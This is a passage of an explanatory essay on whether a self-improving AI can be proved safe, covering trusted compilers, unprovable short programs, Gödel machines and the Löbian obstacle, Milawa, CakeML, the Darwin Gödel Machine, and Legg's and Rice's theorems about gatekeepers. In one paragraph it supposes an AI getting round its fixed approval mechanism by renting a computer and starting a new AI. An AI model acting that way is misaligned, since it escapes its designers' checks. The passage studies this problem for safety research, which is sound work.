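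People can shrink this part of the trusted base by verifying the machine code as well, as seL4's developers did. Their proof would fail if a compiler had inserted a back door, but people then have to trust the tools that compare the machine code with the C source. CompCert itself has to be compiled by another compiler, which Leroy lists as something people still have to trust. *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers* explains that CompCert cannot compile itself because it accepts C but is written in Coq's language. CakeML is another verified compiler, and it can compile itself.

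Diverse double-compiling, which David A. Wheeler named and developed from an idea of Henry Spencer's, can also catch Thompson's attack without a proof. The user compiles the suspect compiler's clean source with an unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler is clean and always gives the same output for the same input, the final machine code should exactly match the suspect compiler's own. A hidden change would show up as a difference, unless the unrelated compiler contained the same trap. Using many proof checkers helps for a similar reason, since an attacker would have to infect the tools behind all of them.

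Thompson warned that the same trick could work at lower levels, including the microcode inside a processor, where it would be almost impossible to detect. Keeping the core small does not remove these layers. The designers of a safe AI would have to verify them, keep them simple or duplicate them.

### Short programs that nobody can verify

The strongest evidence that a short program isn't necessarily simple is that some programs are only a few lines long, yet no one has managed to prove how they behave.

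The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Starting from 27 takes 111 steps and climbs as high as 9,232 on the way. Computers have confirmed the conjecture for every number up to at least 2⁶⁸, about 295 quintillion.

Nobody has proved the Collatz conjecture. In November 2026, Evans (2026) still described it in *Collatz's Fiendish Conjecture* as easy to state and hard to prove, and quoted the mathematician Paul Erdős: "Mathematics may not be ready for such problems." Even with AI's help, progress has been partial. A result on ProofAtlas, a site where AI agents work on open problems, shows that some fixed fraction of all starting numbers reach 1 quickly, in a number of steps no more than 10.46 times the natural logarithm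 of the starting number. It does not settle whether every number reaches 1.

People usually prove that a program stops by finding a quantity that gets smaller at every step and can't shrink forever. If the Collatz program halved every number and rounded down, the number itself would be such a quantity, and the proof would take one line. In the real program the number sometimes rises, and nobody has found another quantity that works.

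The Busy Beaver problem illustrates the same point with even smaller programs. A Turing machine is a simplified computer that moves along an endless tape of cells, each containing 0 or 1. Its program is a table with an entry for each combination of a state the machine can be in and a symbol it can read. Each entry gives either the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state, or an instruction to halt. A five-state machine needs only ten entries. The problem is to find the most steps a machine with a given number of states can take before halting, if the tape starts filled with zeros.

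In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. Proving that this was the record required ruling out every other five-state machine, including the many that never halt. An online collaboration did this in 2024 with a proof in Coq, which established the first new Busy Beaver value in more than 40 years. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how the proof goes through 181,385,789 machines and decides whether each one halts.

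The problem remained unsolved in November 2026 for machines with six states, which have only 12 table entries. One obstacle is a machine called Antihydra, discovered in June 2024. It in effect starts with 8 and keeps multiplying by 3/2, rounding down, to get 12, 18, 27, 40 and so on. It halts only if the odd numbers in this sequence ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. If odd and even numbers turn up about equally often, like heads and tails, this will almost certainly never happen, but no one knows how to prove that it won't. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* classes the six-state case as hard because solving it means solving a problem similar to the Collatz problem.

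Running the machines can't settle the question either. A six-state machine found in 2025 does halt, but only after more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8 steps. Here 10↑↑8 is a tower of eight 10s, each the exponent of the one below. Its value is the number of 10s in a second tower, whose value is the number of 10s in a third. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) notes that such numbers are physically impossible to write out in standard notation.

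Ordinary mathematics can't prove whether some short programs halt. theHigherGeometer (2026) announced a Turing machine with 230 states that halts only if ZFC, the standard set of axioms for mathematics, contains a contradiction. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that if ZFC is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency, and so can't prove that this machine runs forever, even though the machine's table has only 460 entries.

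A long program can be easy to verify. For example, a program might contain a table of a million randomly chosen temperature settings, each of which must be between 15 and 25 degrees. The table's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it, is very large because random numbers have no pattern that would allow a shorter description. But a checker only has to compare each setting with the two limits. Antihydra, a six-state Turing machine, has a tiny Kolmogorov complexity, yet no one has proved whether it halts.

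These examples show that a short core can be hard to prove safe, but designers may still be able to build a provable one. Unlike mathematicians studying the Collatz rule, engineers can change the program when a proof is too hard. For example, they could make the Collatz program stop after 10,000 steps. It would then always stop, though sometimes without reaching 1. Klein and colleagues made similar choices throughout seL4, and proved that every call to the kernel finishes.

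Their experience also shows that making a program as short as possible can be the wrong aim. In 2014, Klein and colleagues wrote that the "radical size reduction" in microkernels adds complexity, because the remaining parts depend heavily on each other. Leroy accepted extra intermediate languages because they made his proofs easier.

The case for a simple core is therefore mainly a case for a modular one, in which each part has a short guarantee that people can rely on without knowing how the part works inside. A longer core takes more work to prove correct, but that may matter less now that AI systems can write long proofs. The specification still needs to be short and clear enough for people to understand, because checking a proof doesn't show whether the specification describes what they wanted. The checker should also be small, so that people can inspect it, verify it or write another.

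It may be harder to make an AI modular than to keep its program short. Yudkowsky's 2002 account of intelligence described specialised processes that depend on one another, and such dependence is why some small changes to seL4 took so much work to verify. The plan could still work if the modules that choose goals and approve changes were separate from the rest of the mind. If they had to rely on everything the AI had learned, a short program would not make the proof any easier.

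## Can a proof of safety survive self-modification?

A self-improving AI would have to prove things about versions of itself that do not exist yet. In 2003 the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber described a program designed to do this, which he called a Gödel machine. Researchers at MIRI later found that the most natural way for such a program to verify its successors conflicts with a theorem of logic. A few real programs avoid this conflict, but none of them is an AI.

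### The Gödel machine

According to Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines*, the machine may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after finding a proof that the rewrite is useful. In *2006* (2007), a short history of AI, he listed what its original software contains:

- Axioms describe the hardware, the software itself and whatever the designers know about the environment.
- A utility function scores outcomes, for example by adding up all future rewards.
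- A proof searcher tries out proofs and programs until it finds a program that would rewrite the software, together with a proof that this would increase utility.

Suppose the machine earns a point for every problem it solves, solves one a second, and has an hour left. A rewrite would take 10 minutes to install and would then double the machine's speed. The machine would solve 6,000 problems instead of 3,600, so the rewrite is useful. With only 15 minutes left, it would solve 600 instead of 900, so no correct proof could show that the rewrite is useful.

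The proof must also show that rewriting now is better than continuing to look for other rewrites. Schmidhuber therefore calls every accepted rewrite globally optimal, but it is optimal only relative to the axioms and the utility function. If the axioms describe the hardware wrongly, a proved improvement could be disastrous, and a utility function that leaves out safety gives no protection.

A Gödel machine might also run for a very long time without changing anything. *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* accepts that the machine can make only changes whose usefulness is "provable at all", and adds that if no provably useful rewrite exists, humans will not find one either. That is true, but people often improve software on much weaker evidence than a proof.

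The machine may even delete its proof searcher if it can prove that this is worthwhile. A new version that keeps a proof searcher will make further changes based on proofs that the old version has not checked. To prove that the new version is an improvement, the old version needs a justification for relying on those proofs.

### Why a system cannot vouch for its own proofs

Suppose a parent AI and its successor both reason in T, a formal system with fixed axioms and rules that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. The successor acts only after finding a proof in T that the action is safe. The parent wants to prove, also in T, that everything the successor does will be safe. The obvious argument has three steps:

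1. If the successor takes an action, it has found a proof in T that the action is safe.
2. So "this action is safe" is provable in T.
3. So the action is safe.

Anyone who trusts T will accept step 3, but T cannot justify it. Let S be the statement that a particular action is safe. Step 3 requires T to prove "if T proves S, then S". By Löb's theorem (1955), T can prove this only if it can also prove S. The parent can therefore take step 3 only for actions that T can already prove safe without mentioning the successor.

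The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves S, then S". Let T′ be T plus the assumption that S is false.

- In T′, S is false, so it follows that T does not prove S.
- If T does not prove S, then adding "S is false" to T creates no contradiction. In other words, T′ is consistent.
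- T′ has now proved its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it must contain a contradiction.
- Since assuming that S is false leads to a contradiction, T proves S.

If T could justify step 3 for every statement, it could justify it for "0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that 0 = 1, so its safety proofs would be worthless.

When the successor presents a finished proof that an action is safe, the parent can check each line and reach the same conclusion. The difficulty is with proofs that nobody has found yet. These matter most, because the point of building a smarter successor is to find good actions the parent could not.

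*Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning* (Kumar and Fallenstein, 2017) uses the term "Vingean reflection" for reasoning about a more powerful agent whose thoughts one can't follow in detail. The same problem arises when an AI has to rely on another AI that is not its successor. The Future of Life Institute's summary of the grant that supported this work, which has the same title, compares such problems to the liar paradox ("this sentence is false").

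### Trusting a weaker system

The parent could add an axiom to T stating that everything T proves is true. This creates a stronger system, T₁, which can prove that T's theorems are true but not that all of its own are. Adding the same kind of axiom about T₁ creates T₂, and so on. An AI that reasons in T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that reasons in T₉₉, which can approve one that reasons in T₉₈. Kumar and Fallenstein call this descending trust.

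The chain must end, but designers could postpone the end almost indefinitely by starting at level 10¹⁰⁰, a number that takes only a few symbols to write. A more serious weakness is that no AI in the chain can trust an equal. Two copies of the same AI, both at level 50, could not rely on each other's unseen proofs, and neither could approve a successor whose logic is as strong as its own.

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff modelled agents that approve the construction of highly similar successors with similar goals, so that the generations repeat like tiles on a floor. They named the difficulty of approving such successors the Löbian obstacle and showed that technical methods could avoid it in some formal models. They did not find a satisfactory rule for agents that must act on probabilities, as any AI in the real world must.

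### A proof that covers any number of updates

Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, implemented model polymorphism, one of these methods, in the proof assistant HOL4. Their example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file. It can replace itself with an updated version, and the update may change the part that approves later updates.

Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and any later versions it permits, behave safely for t updates. The aim is to show that Safe(t, v₀) holds for every t, where v₀ is the original version. To do this, we have to be able to infer "this new version is safe" from "this new version came with a proof of safety."

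HOL4's logic can't show this about its own proofs, so Fallenstein and Kumar added the assumption that there is a set whose size is a strongly inaccessible cardinal. This is an uncountable size so large that certain standard ways of building bigger sets from smaller ones never reach it. A set this large can contain a complete mathematical model of HOL4's logic. Every statement provable in the logic is true in the model, and their software proves that a given statement means the same inside the model as outside. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) notes that Kumar had earlier built such a model by assuming that HOL contains a model of set theory. The new work derived that assumption from a simpler axiom.

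Each of these cardinals adds one level of trust. Let L(n) be the assumption that there are n of them. The operating system installs version v only if it receives a proof that, for every t, L(t) implies Safe(t, v). Fallenstein and Kumar's theorem then gives the slightly weaker conclusion that L(t + 1) implies Safe(t, v).

Suppose there are four such cardinals. By the theorem, any version that v₀ accepts is safe for three updates. Installing that version is itself an update, so v₀ is safe for four. Trusting the new version requires one extra cardinal, but that version has one fewer update left to cover. The two changes cancel, and the new version can use the same argument about its own successors.

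Unlike descending trust, this method does not require each version to use a weaker rule than its parent. The proof covers every value of t at once, so nobody has to choose the number of updates in advance. But the method requires assuming L(t) for every t. The standard axioms of mathematics, if consistent, can't prove this, although it follows from a stronger assumption that set theorists often use. For an AI that acts in the physical world, the assumption about L(t) is probably one of the less doubtful parts of the trusted base, since a faulty sensor is a much more likely cause of failure.

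The software could prove the principle for a wide range of statements. Fallenstein and Kumar left it to later work to build a system that modified itself in this way.

### The suggester and the verifier

By 2017 Kumar and Fallenstein had started on such a system. They placed it in Botworld, a simulated grid in which robots can build, inspect, destroy and reprogram one another. The aim was a robot controller that could replace itself with a provably safe one of the same general design. "Safe" might mean, for example, that a certain robot is never destroyed. The controller works in three steps:

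1. A complicated, untrusted program called the suggester proposes a command and a proof that it is no worse than a default command.
2. A simple, trusted program called the verifier checks the proof.
3. If the proof passes, the controller carries out the proposed command. Otherwise it carries out the default.

The suggester could be as sophisticated and unreadable as its designers liked, because a mistake in it could only make the controller fall back on the default. CompCert divides the work in the same way when it assigns values to registers.

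The division doesn't remove the Löbian obstacle by itself. If the suggested command is to install a successor, the proof must show that the successor's future commands will be safe, and the successor will choose those commands based on its own proofs. Kumar and Fallenstein therefore planned to use model polymorphism in these proofs.

They described Botworld in HOL4, designed the controller and proved part of its correctness. One problem was the number of definitions, because each of the suggester's proofs needed an internal copy of Botworld, its scoring rules and the machinery for model polymorphism. Processing time grew faster than the number of definitions. The verifier also had no verified way to run a program it received as data, so they had to insert the suggester's code directly into the controller.

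Kumar estimated that finishing the agent would take another 4 person-years. The tools it relied on had already taken more than 25. AI systems that write millions of lines of proof could probably do much of this work faster now. But the project was a test in a toy world with a precise definition of safety. Kumar and Fallenstein thought proofs about AI systems in general were premature because nobody had clear specifications for them.

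### A prover that upgrades its own checker

The theorem prover Milawa already replaces its own proof checker, and there is a proof that this is safe. *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) describes how Milawa starts from a kernel of 1,700 lines of Lisp and installs ten increasingly powerful checkers, one after another.

The original checker accepts only the most basic steps of logic. To get from "A or B" to "B or A", for example, a proof must include an intermediate line, "not A or A", and apply a rule that combines it with "A or B". The next checker accepts this inference as one step. The final checker can accept a sequence of rewriting and case analysis as one step.

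Before the kernel installs a new checker, the current one must accept a proof of what Davis and Myreen call the fidelity claim. Roughly, the claim is that whenever the new checker accepts a proof of a statement, there is a full-length proof of the same statement that the original checker would accept. It is enough to prove that the full-length proof exists, without writing it out.

This avoids Löb's theorem because the fidelity claim is only that anything provable by the new method is provable by the old one, not that provable statements are true. A system can prove the fidelity claim about its own logic without proving itself consistent.

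The upgrades made proofs much smaller and faster to check. Davis and Myreen had Milawa write the same moderately difficult proof for each checker. For the original checker, the attempt failed after using more than 25 gigabytes of memory. The second checker took almost nine hours to check its version. The final checker's version was about 300 times smaller and took less than three minutes to check.

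The upgrades also had to happen in stages, because a direct proof that the final checker was faithful would have been too large to build. The proof for the first upgrade was manageable at 1.7 gigabytes, and each new checker made the next proof shorter. The whole sequence took five days to run on verified software, and its proofs contained more than 13,000 theorems.

The kernel still can't prove that its own logic is sound, but Davis and Myreen proved this in HOL4, a separate theorem prover. Their proof covers Milawa's logic, the kernel's source code and 8,200 machine instructions in the runtime, the software that executes Lisp programs. It shows that Milawa will never prove a false statement, whichever checkers the user installs. People still have to trust HOL4, the description of the processor and a small amount of unverified code, but they don't have to trust the new checkers separately.

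Milawa's later versions are faster, but they can prove only what the original checker could have proved with unlimited time and memory. Fallenstein and Kumar suggested a more flexible rule that would admit a new checker if everything it accepts is true, even if it accepts statements the old checker could never have proved. That rule would require assumptions like those about large cardinals, because it depends on truth as well as provability.

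### A compiler that compiles itself

CakeML, the verified compiler that can compile itself, translates a programming language related to ML. Its developers can define a program in HOL4's logic, prove things about it there, and then translate it into code. *Proof-Producing Synthesis of ML from HOL* (Myreen and Owens, 2012) showed how to produce a proof along with each translation, so people no longer had to trust the translator.

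*Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers* proposes a self-improving compiler as a test case for AI safety. Its basic argument is an induction that starts by assuming someone has proved that the compiler's source code describes a correct compiler, meaning one that only produces programs that behave like the programs it was given.

- The first working compiler, C₀, is correct.
- C₀ translates the compiler's own source code and produces C₁. Since C₀ is correct, C₁ behaves as that source code describes, so C₁ is also a correct compiler.
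- C₁ translates the source code again and produces C₂, which is correct for the same reason.

The argument holds for any number of rounds. Successive versions may run faster or use less memory, but all must meet the same specification. Löb's theorem is not an obstacle because no compiler has to rely on another's proofs. One theorem about translation, proved outside the process, applies at every step.

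However, an ordinary compiler would soon stop improving, because if C₁ and C₂ always make the same choices, they will produce identical code from identical source. The proposed challenge therefore includes a large search, run on many processors in parallel, for better ways to translate a program. A faster compiler could examine more possibilities in the same time and might find a better version of itself. The challenge also includes proving properties other than correct output, such as not leaking secrets through timing.

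A compiler is a favourable case because "the new program behaves like the old one" is a precise requirement that doesn't change as the compiler improves. An AI's successor is supposed to choose better actions, so it must sometimes act differently from the old version.

### Could an open-ended AI avoid the obstacle?

A proof of safety could survive self-modification if the designers kept the approval mechanism fixed. Fallenstein and Kumar describe a simple rule for their operating system. An update needs a proof that it will behave safely until the next replacement, and a comparison of the code must confirm that the checker and the rest of the replacement mechanism have not changed. The designers prove once, from outside the system, that the checker accepts only valid proofs and that the conclusions of valid proofs are true, so the AI never has to prove this about itself.

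With this arrangement, a proof of safety can survive unlimited self-modification. The AI could still replace its learning methods, its knowledge and the program that searches for proofs. It could also make the checker faster if the mechanism allowed upgrades like Milawa's. The only thing it could not do is adopt a logic that could prove things the original could not.

This restriction probably matters little for capability. Lean's logic was already strong enough for the proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis, so an AI could make great progress in mathematics without stronger axioms. To change its logic, an AI would need something like model polymorphism, or it could ask people to examine the change.

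A fixed mechanism is harder to enforce when an AI can act in the world. The AI could rent a computer and start a new AI there without using its own replacement mechanism. A proof that this action is safe must cover whatever the new AI does, and if the new AI acts on its own proofs, the Löbian obstacle applies again. The designers could require every AI it builds to contain the same checker, but they would then have to define what counts as building an AI, including cases where the first AI pays a person to build one or publishes instructions.

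The AI would also have to prove that each update was safe. This was possible for Milawa and CakeML because they have exact specifications and don't depend on guesses about the outside world. An AI has to act on uncertain beliefs, and its designers may want it to change how it forms them. Kumar and Fallenstein wrote that a better design would need, among other things, to support reasoning without proofs. A strict rule requiring proof would also reject some safe updates because the AI can't prove them safe.

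### Replacing proof with tests

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the best-known attempt to put Schmidhuber's idea into practice, does not use proofs. The researchers argued that it is impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI will be beneficial. For example, a new testing tool might seem certain to help an AI that writes code, but it could confuse the underlying language model. They instead let the AI make changes and measured the results.

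The system starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to edit and run code. It repeats the following cycle:

1. The system chooses a parent from an archive of earlier agents. Agents with high scores are more likely to be chosen, as are agents with few working descendants, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent examines records of its own test results, proposes an improvement and edits a copy of its code.
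3. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks.
4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if its score is lower than its parent's.

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet making the changes. On SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Among other things, the agents had learned to edit parts of files instead of replacing whole files, and to make several attempts at a task and pick the best. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

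Keeping weaker agents helped. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their parents. Results were worse if the system always modified the latest working agent, or if the original agent made all the changes. The improvements also carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent scored 19.0% and the improved one 59.5%.

The Darwin Gödel Machine changed much less of itself than a Gödel machine could. The language model's weights stayed the same, and the agents could not alter the rules for choosing parents or maintaining the archive. Like Goertzel's GOLEM, it had a fixed outer program that evaluated the parts that changed.

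The argument against proof is also weaker for safety than for usefulness. A Gödel machine has to prove that a change will increase its utility, but Yudkowsky's plan only required proof that the AI's goals and safeguards would survive. A developer could use tests to choose the most useful change and still require a proof that it preserves some safety property. A self-improving compiler could work this way, using speed tests to choose among versions that have all been proved correct.

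Zhang and colleagues required no safety proofs. They ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits and recorded every change. They reported no harmful behaviour, but warned that if tests left out important properties such as safety, repeated self-improvement could amplify misalignment. Tests can also miss rare failures. Even the most promising SWE-bench agents were tested on only 200 tasks, and an agent that did something dangerous once in 10,000 tasks would complete 200 safely about 98% of the time.

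In theory, a statistical guarantee of safety could survive any number of self-modifications. Suppose a score between 0 and 1 measures an AI's safety, and a catastrophe means that the score falls to 0 and stays there. If no modification lowers the score on average, an AI that starts at 0.99 has at least a 99% chance of never causing a catastrophe. Otherwise, the score would fall to 0 in more than 1% of cases and, since it can't exceed 1, its average would drop below 0.99. However, nobody knows how to measure such a score, or how to show that modifications won't lower it in situations the AI has never encountered.

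Later systems have concentrated on choosing better changes and better tests. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, co-written with Schmidhuber, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier systems were built on the assumption that the agents with the best test scores would also produce the best successors. An agent can be good at fixing other people's software without being good at improving itself, so their system judges an agent's potential by how well its descendants perform.

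The University of Cambridge's *Who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) describes a system called RQGM that also upgrades the evaluator, the part that judges the agents. RQGM keeps the evaluator fixed while the agents improve, then replaces it with a more demanding one. This prevents the tests from becoming too easy, but a harder test is not necessarily a better test of safety. Milawa installs a new checker only with a proof that the original could have proved everything the new one accepts. A comparable proof for a new set of tests would first require an exact statement of what the tests are supposed to guarantee.

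## Do impossibility theorems rule out a simple, capable and provable AI?

Löb's theorem limits what an AI can prove about its own reasoning, and two other results seem to threaten the plan to build a provably safe AI from a small core. In 2006 Shane Legg proved that a program able to predict a wide enough range of patterns must be complex, and that beyond a certain point no proof can establish that a program has this ability. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no method can decide, for every program, whether it behaves in a required way. If these results apply to the AI that people want to build, a small core might not be able to be both powerful and provable.

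### Why a powerful predictor must be complex

Legg (2006) studied prediction because an AI that chooses actions has to predict their results. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* defines a predictor as a program that reads the beginning of a sequence of 0s and 1s and always outputs a guess for the next symbol. A predictor learns a sequence if, after some point, it makes no more mistakes. Legg allowed predictors unlimited time, memory and data, and considered only sequences that some program can generate. A sequence's complexity here is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it.

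A simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. For example, a program that always guesses 0 will learn any sequence that starts with a million random digits and then continues with 0s forever. But every predictor fails completely on at least one sequence. We can construct that sequence by running the predictor and always writing the opposite of its guess.

Suppose the predictor repeats the last symbol it has read, and guesses 0 at the start.

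- Its first guess is 0, so the first symbol is 1.
- It has now read a 1 and guesses 1, so the second symbol is 0.
- It has now read a 0 and guesses 0, so the third symbol is 1.

The sequence is 101010..., and the predictor is wrong at every place, although most people would see the pattern at once.

A program that generates this sequence needs only the predictor and a short instruction to reverse each guess. If the predictor has complexity K and the instruction adds c bits, the sequence has complexity at most K + c. If the predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n, the sequence that defeats it must have complexity greater than n, so K + c > n, or K > n − c. The predictor's own complexity must therefore be about n or more, a result known as Legg's complexity theorem. Random guessing doesn't help, because an opponent can always write the symbol that the predictor is less likely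 to guess.

Predictors this powerful do exist, and their complexity need only be slightly greater than n. Let h be the number of programs of up to n bits that generate endless sequences rather than stopping or getting stuck. Legg's predictor runs all the programs side by side, waits until h of them have produced enough symbols, and copies one whose output matches the sequence so far. Nearly all of this predictor's complexity comes from h, a number of up to n + 1 bits that no general method can calculate. A predictor can therefore be complex in Legg's sense even if it consists of only a page of code and one enormous number, and contains no knowledge of the world.

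Legg's theorem applies to the core itself, because a predictor's complexity doesn't include what it learns from the sequence. More data therefore can't enable a simple core to predict every sequence up to a high complexity.

### Why no proof can identify the most powerful predictors

Legg's unprovability theorem concerns any formal system that proves only true statements. For each such system there is a limit m. When n is greater than m, the system can't prove of any particular predictor that it learns every sequence of complexity up to n, even though such predictors exist. The argument has five steps:

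1. Choose n, and write a program that goes through all possible proofs until it finds one showing that some predictor p has this power. The program then prints p and stops.
2. This search program is short. Most of it is the same for every n, and writing down n takes only about log₂ n bits, which is 20 bits when n is a million.
3. If the search succeeds, the search program is a short description of p. The complexity of p is then at most a fixed amount plus about log₂ n.
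4. By the complexity theorem, the complexity of p is at least n − c.
5. Since n grows much faster than log₂ n, steps 3 and 4 contradict each other when n is large. The search therefore never succeeds, and no such proof exists.

Suppose the fixed part of the search program takes 1,000 bits. When n is a million, the whole program takes little more than 1,020 bits, but p would need a complexity of nearly a million bits.

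Legg estimated that m would be around 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system and programming language. A thousand bits is only 125 characters of ordinary text, so the limit is low. He concluded that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. He extended both theorems to programs that learn to choose actions for reward, since they also have to predict.

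### How far Legg's theorems reach

Both theorems concern predictors that learn every sequence up to some complexity, including sequences that no real computer could produce. Legg also proved that one small, fixed predictor can learn any sequence that some program generates fast enough, meaning that it writes the first n symbols in fewer than 2ⁿ steps for all large enough n. After reading n symbols, the predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps. It then checks the programs in a fixed order and predicts the next symbol of the first one whose output matches what it has read.

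This predictor fails to learn a sequence only if every program that generates the sequence exceeds the 2ⁿ limit again and again. A program that exceeds the limit at the 100th symbol needs at least 1.3 × 10³⁰ steps to reach that symbol, or about 40,000 years on a machine that performs a billion billion steps a second. Legg wrote that the sequences that require complex predictors are practically impossible to compute. His theorems therefore don't rule out a simple program that learns every pattern a computer could feasibly generate.

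However, the small predictor is far too slow to use. After 20 symbols, it has to run about two million programs for about two million steps each, a total of 4.4 trillion steps. After 100 symbols, it needs about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps.

The reversal argument also works when time is limited. If a predictor is both small and fast, the sequence that defeats it is simple and quick to generate. A predictor that learns every such sequence must therefore be more complex or slower than the programs that generate them. This trade-off is the part of Legg's work most relevant to a practical AI, but it leaves designers plenty of room. A program of 10,000 lines with 40 characters each contains 3.2 million bits. Even if it compressed to a tenth of that, the complexity theorem would still allow it to learn every sequence with a complexity of up to about 320,000 bits. A sequence that makes a predictor wrong at every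 step is also unlikely to arise by chance, although an opponent with a copy of the code could produce one.

The unprovability theorem rules out proofs that a predictor is powerful, which is different from ruling out proofs that an AI is safe. Legg tried to get from the first to the second in a blog post called "Unprovability of Friendly AI". According to the blog Nintil, he thought he had a sketch of a proof, but it "wasn't solid". A Nintil reader understood the argument to be that a proof that an AI is both powerful and safe would include a proof that it is powerful, which is impossible. The reader replied that researchers could instead prove that if the AI is powerful, then it is safe.

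Some safety proofs don't depend on how powerful a predictor is. Suppose the water tank's controller uses predictions of when people will need water, but still runs the pump only when the level is 95 litres or less. The tank can't overflow, however bad the predictions are. The proof that Yudkowsky wanted has a similar form, since it would show that the AI acts on its beliefs, but not that those beliefs are true.

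This reply is weaker when safety depends on good predictions. An AI that must avoid injuring people has to foresee which actions would injure them, so a proof that it always succeeds would have to cover its predictions. Legg's theorem doesn't rule out such a proof for a limited set of situations, but the designers would first need a world model that describes those situations correctly.

### Rice's theorem

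*A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) states Rice's theorem as "no non-trivial semantic property of programs is decidable". A semantic property depends on what a program does, not on how its code is written. It is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't, and decidable if one algorithm can correctly determine whether any given program has it. For example, whether a program will ever open a certain valve is a semantic property, while whether it has fewer than 100 lines depends only on its text and is easy to check.

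Suppose someone had an algorithm that could tell whether any given program ever opens the valve. Take a program M that has nothing to do with valves, and add an instruction at the end to open the valve. The new program opens the valve if and only if M finishes. The algorithm could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

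Jilk (2016) applied the same reasoning to AI in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, showing that no algorithm can determine for every agent whether it meets a given standard of behaviour. Jilk also questioned whether researchers should use the language of certainty about AI risk. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) concludes more narrowly that people may be able to verify restricted systems, but that a general procedure is unlikely to be able to certify AI systems in open-ended conditions.

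### What a gatekeeper can certify

A self-improving AI needs a mechanism to approve its changes, and that mechanism will have to judge programs its designers have never seen. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) studies such a gatekeeper. An AI assistant submits programs, and the gatekeeper may approve one only if there is a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a machine can check. The paper considers three rules.

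- **Never open the safe.** A record of the safe opening proves a violation. But however long a program has run without opening it, the next step might.
- **Publish the same report whichever of two secrets you hold.** Two reports that match so far may differ later. If one is shorter, the program may have leaked the secret or may just be running more slowly.
- **Answer every request eventually.** Answering one request doesn't prove that the program will answer the next, and an answer that hasn't arrived may still come.

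Pérez-Acle proved that certificates can cover every violation of the first rule, but no system of certificates can cover every program that obeys it without also approving some that don't. For the other two rules, certificates can't cover all the violations either. The theorem applies to systems meant to work for every program, so it doesn't prevent people from proving that a particular program will never do something, as the tank proof does.

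One of his examples is a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. This program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody had proved by November 2026. Computer searches have found no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, so the program would pass any practical test.

Another example shows that even a very good gatekeeper must reject some safe programs. The program searches for a certificate that the gatekeeper would accept as proof of the program's own safety, and opens the safe if it finds one. If such a certificate existed, the program would be unsafe and the gatekeeper would approve it anyway. So if the gatekeeper never approves an unsafe program, no such certificate exists, the search never ends and the safe stays shut. The program is safe, but the gatekeeper can't approve it. It is also only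 slightly longer than the gatekeeper's own code. Pérez-Acle built one for each of four simple gatekeepers, adding fewer than 950 characters each time.

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, used a similar program to compare AI with people. Their program runs forever if a certain AI says that the program will stop, and otherwise stops at once. An AI that never makes a false claim can't say that the program will stop. People who trust the AI can work this out, so they know that the program stops. Panigrahy and Sharan concluded that an AI can't be accurate, trusted and as good as humans at reasoning, if being as good as humans means solving every problem that a human can provably solve.

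This definition is very strict. The same trick works against people, because nobody can correctly predict that a program will stop if it is built to run forever whenever they make that prediction. An AI that fails only on puzzles about its own answers could still be extremely capable.

### Why a time limit is not enough

A time limit makes the gatekeeper's question decidable, because the gatekeeper can run the program until the limit and see what happens. Pérez-Acle showed that no gatekeeper can always be right and always be much faster than running the program. The counterexample is a program that runs the gatekeeper on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the gatekeeper predicts, which it has time to do if the prediction arrives well before the limit.

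He tested eight gatekeepers against programs of this kind, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. Only the one that ran each program for the full time was right at every limit.

Every real computer is finite, so in principle someone could check all its possible states. But a computer with just 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A gatekeeper that must always be right about programs that can use all of this memory needs a comparable number of steps in the worst case.

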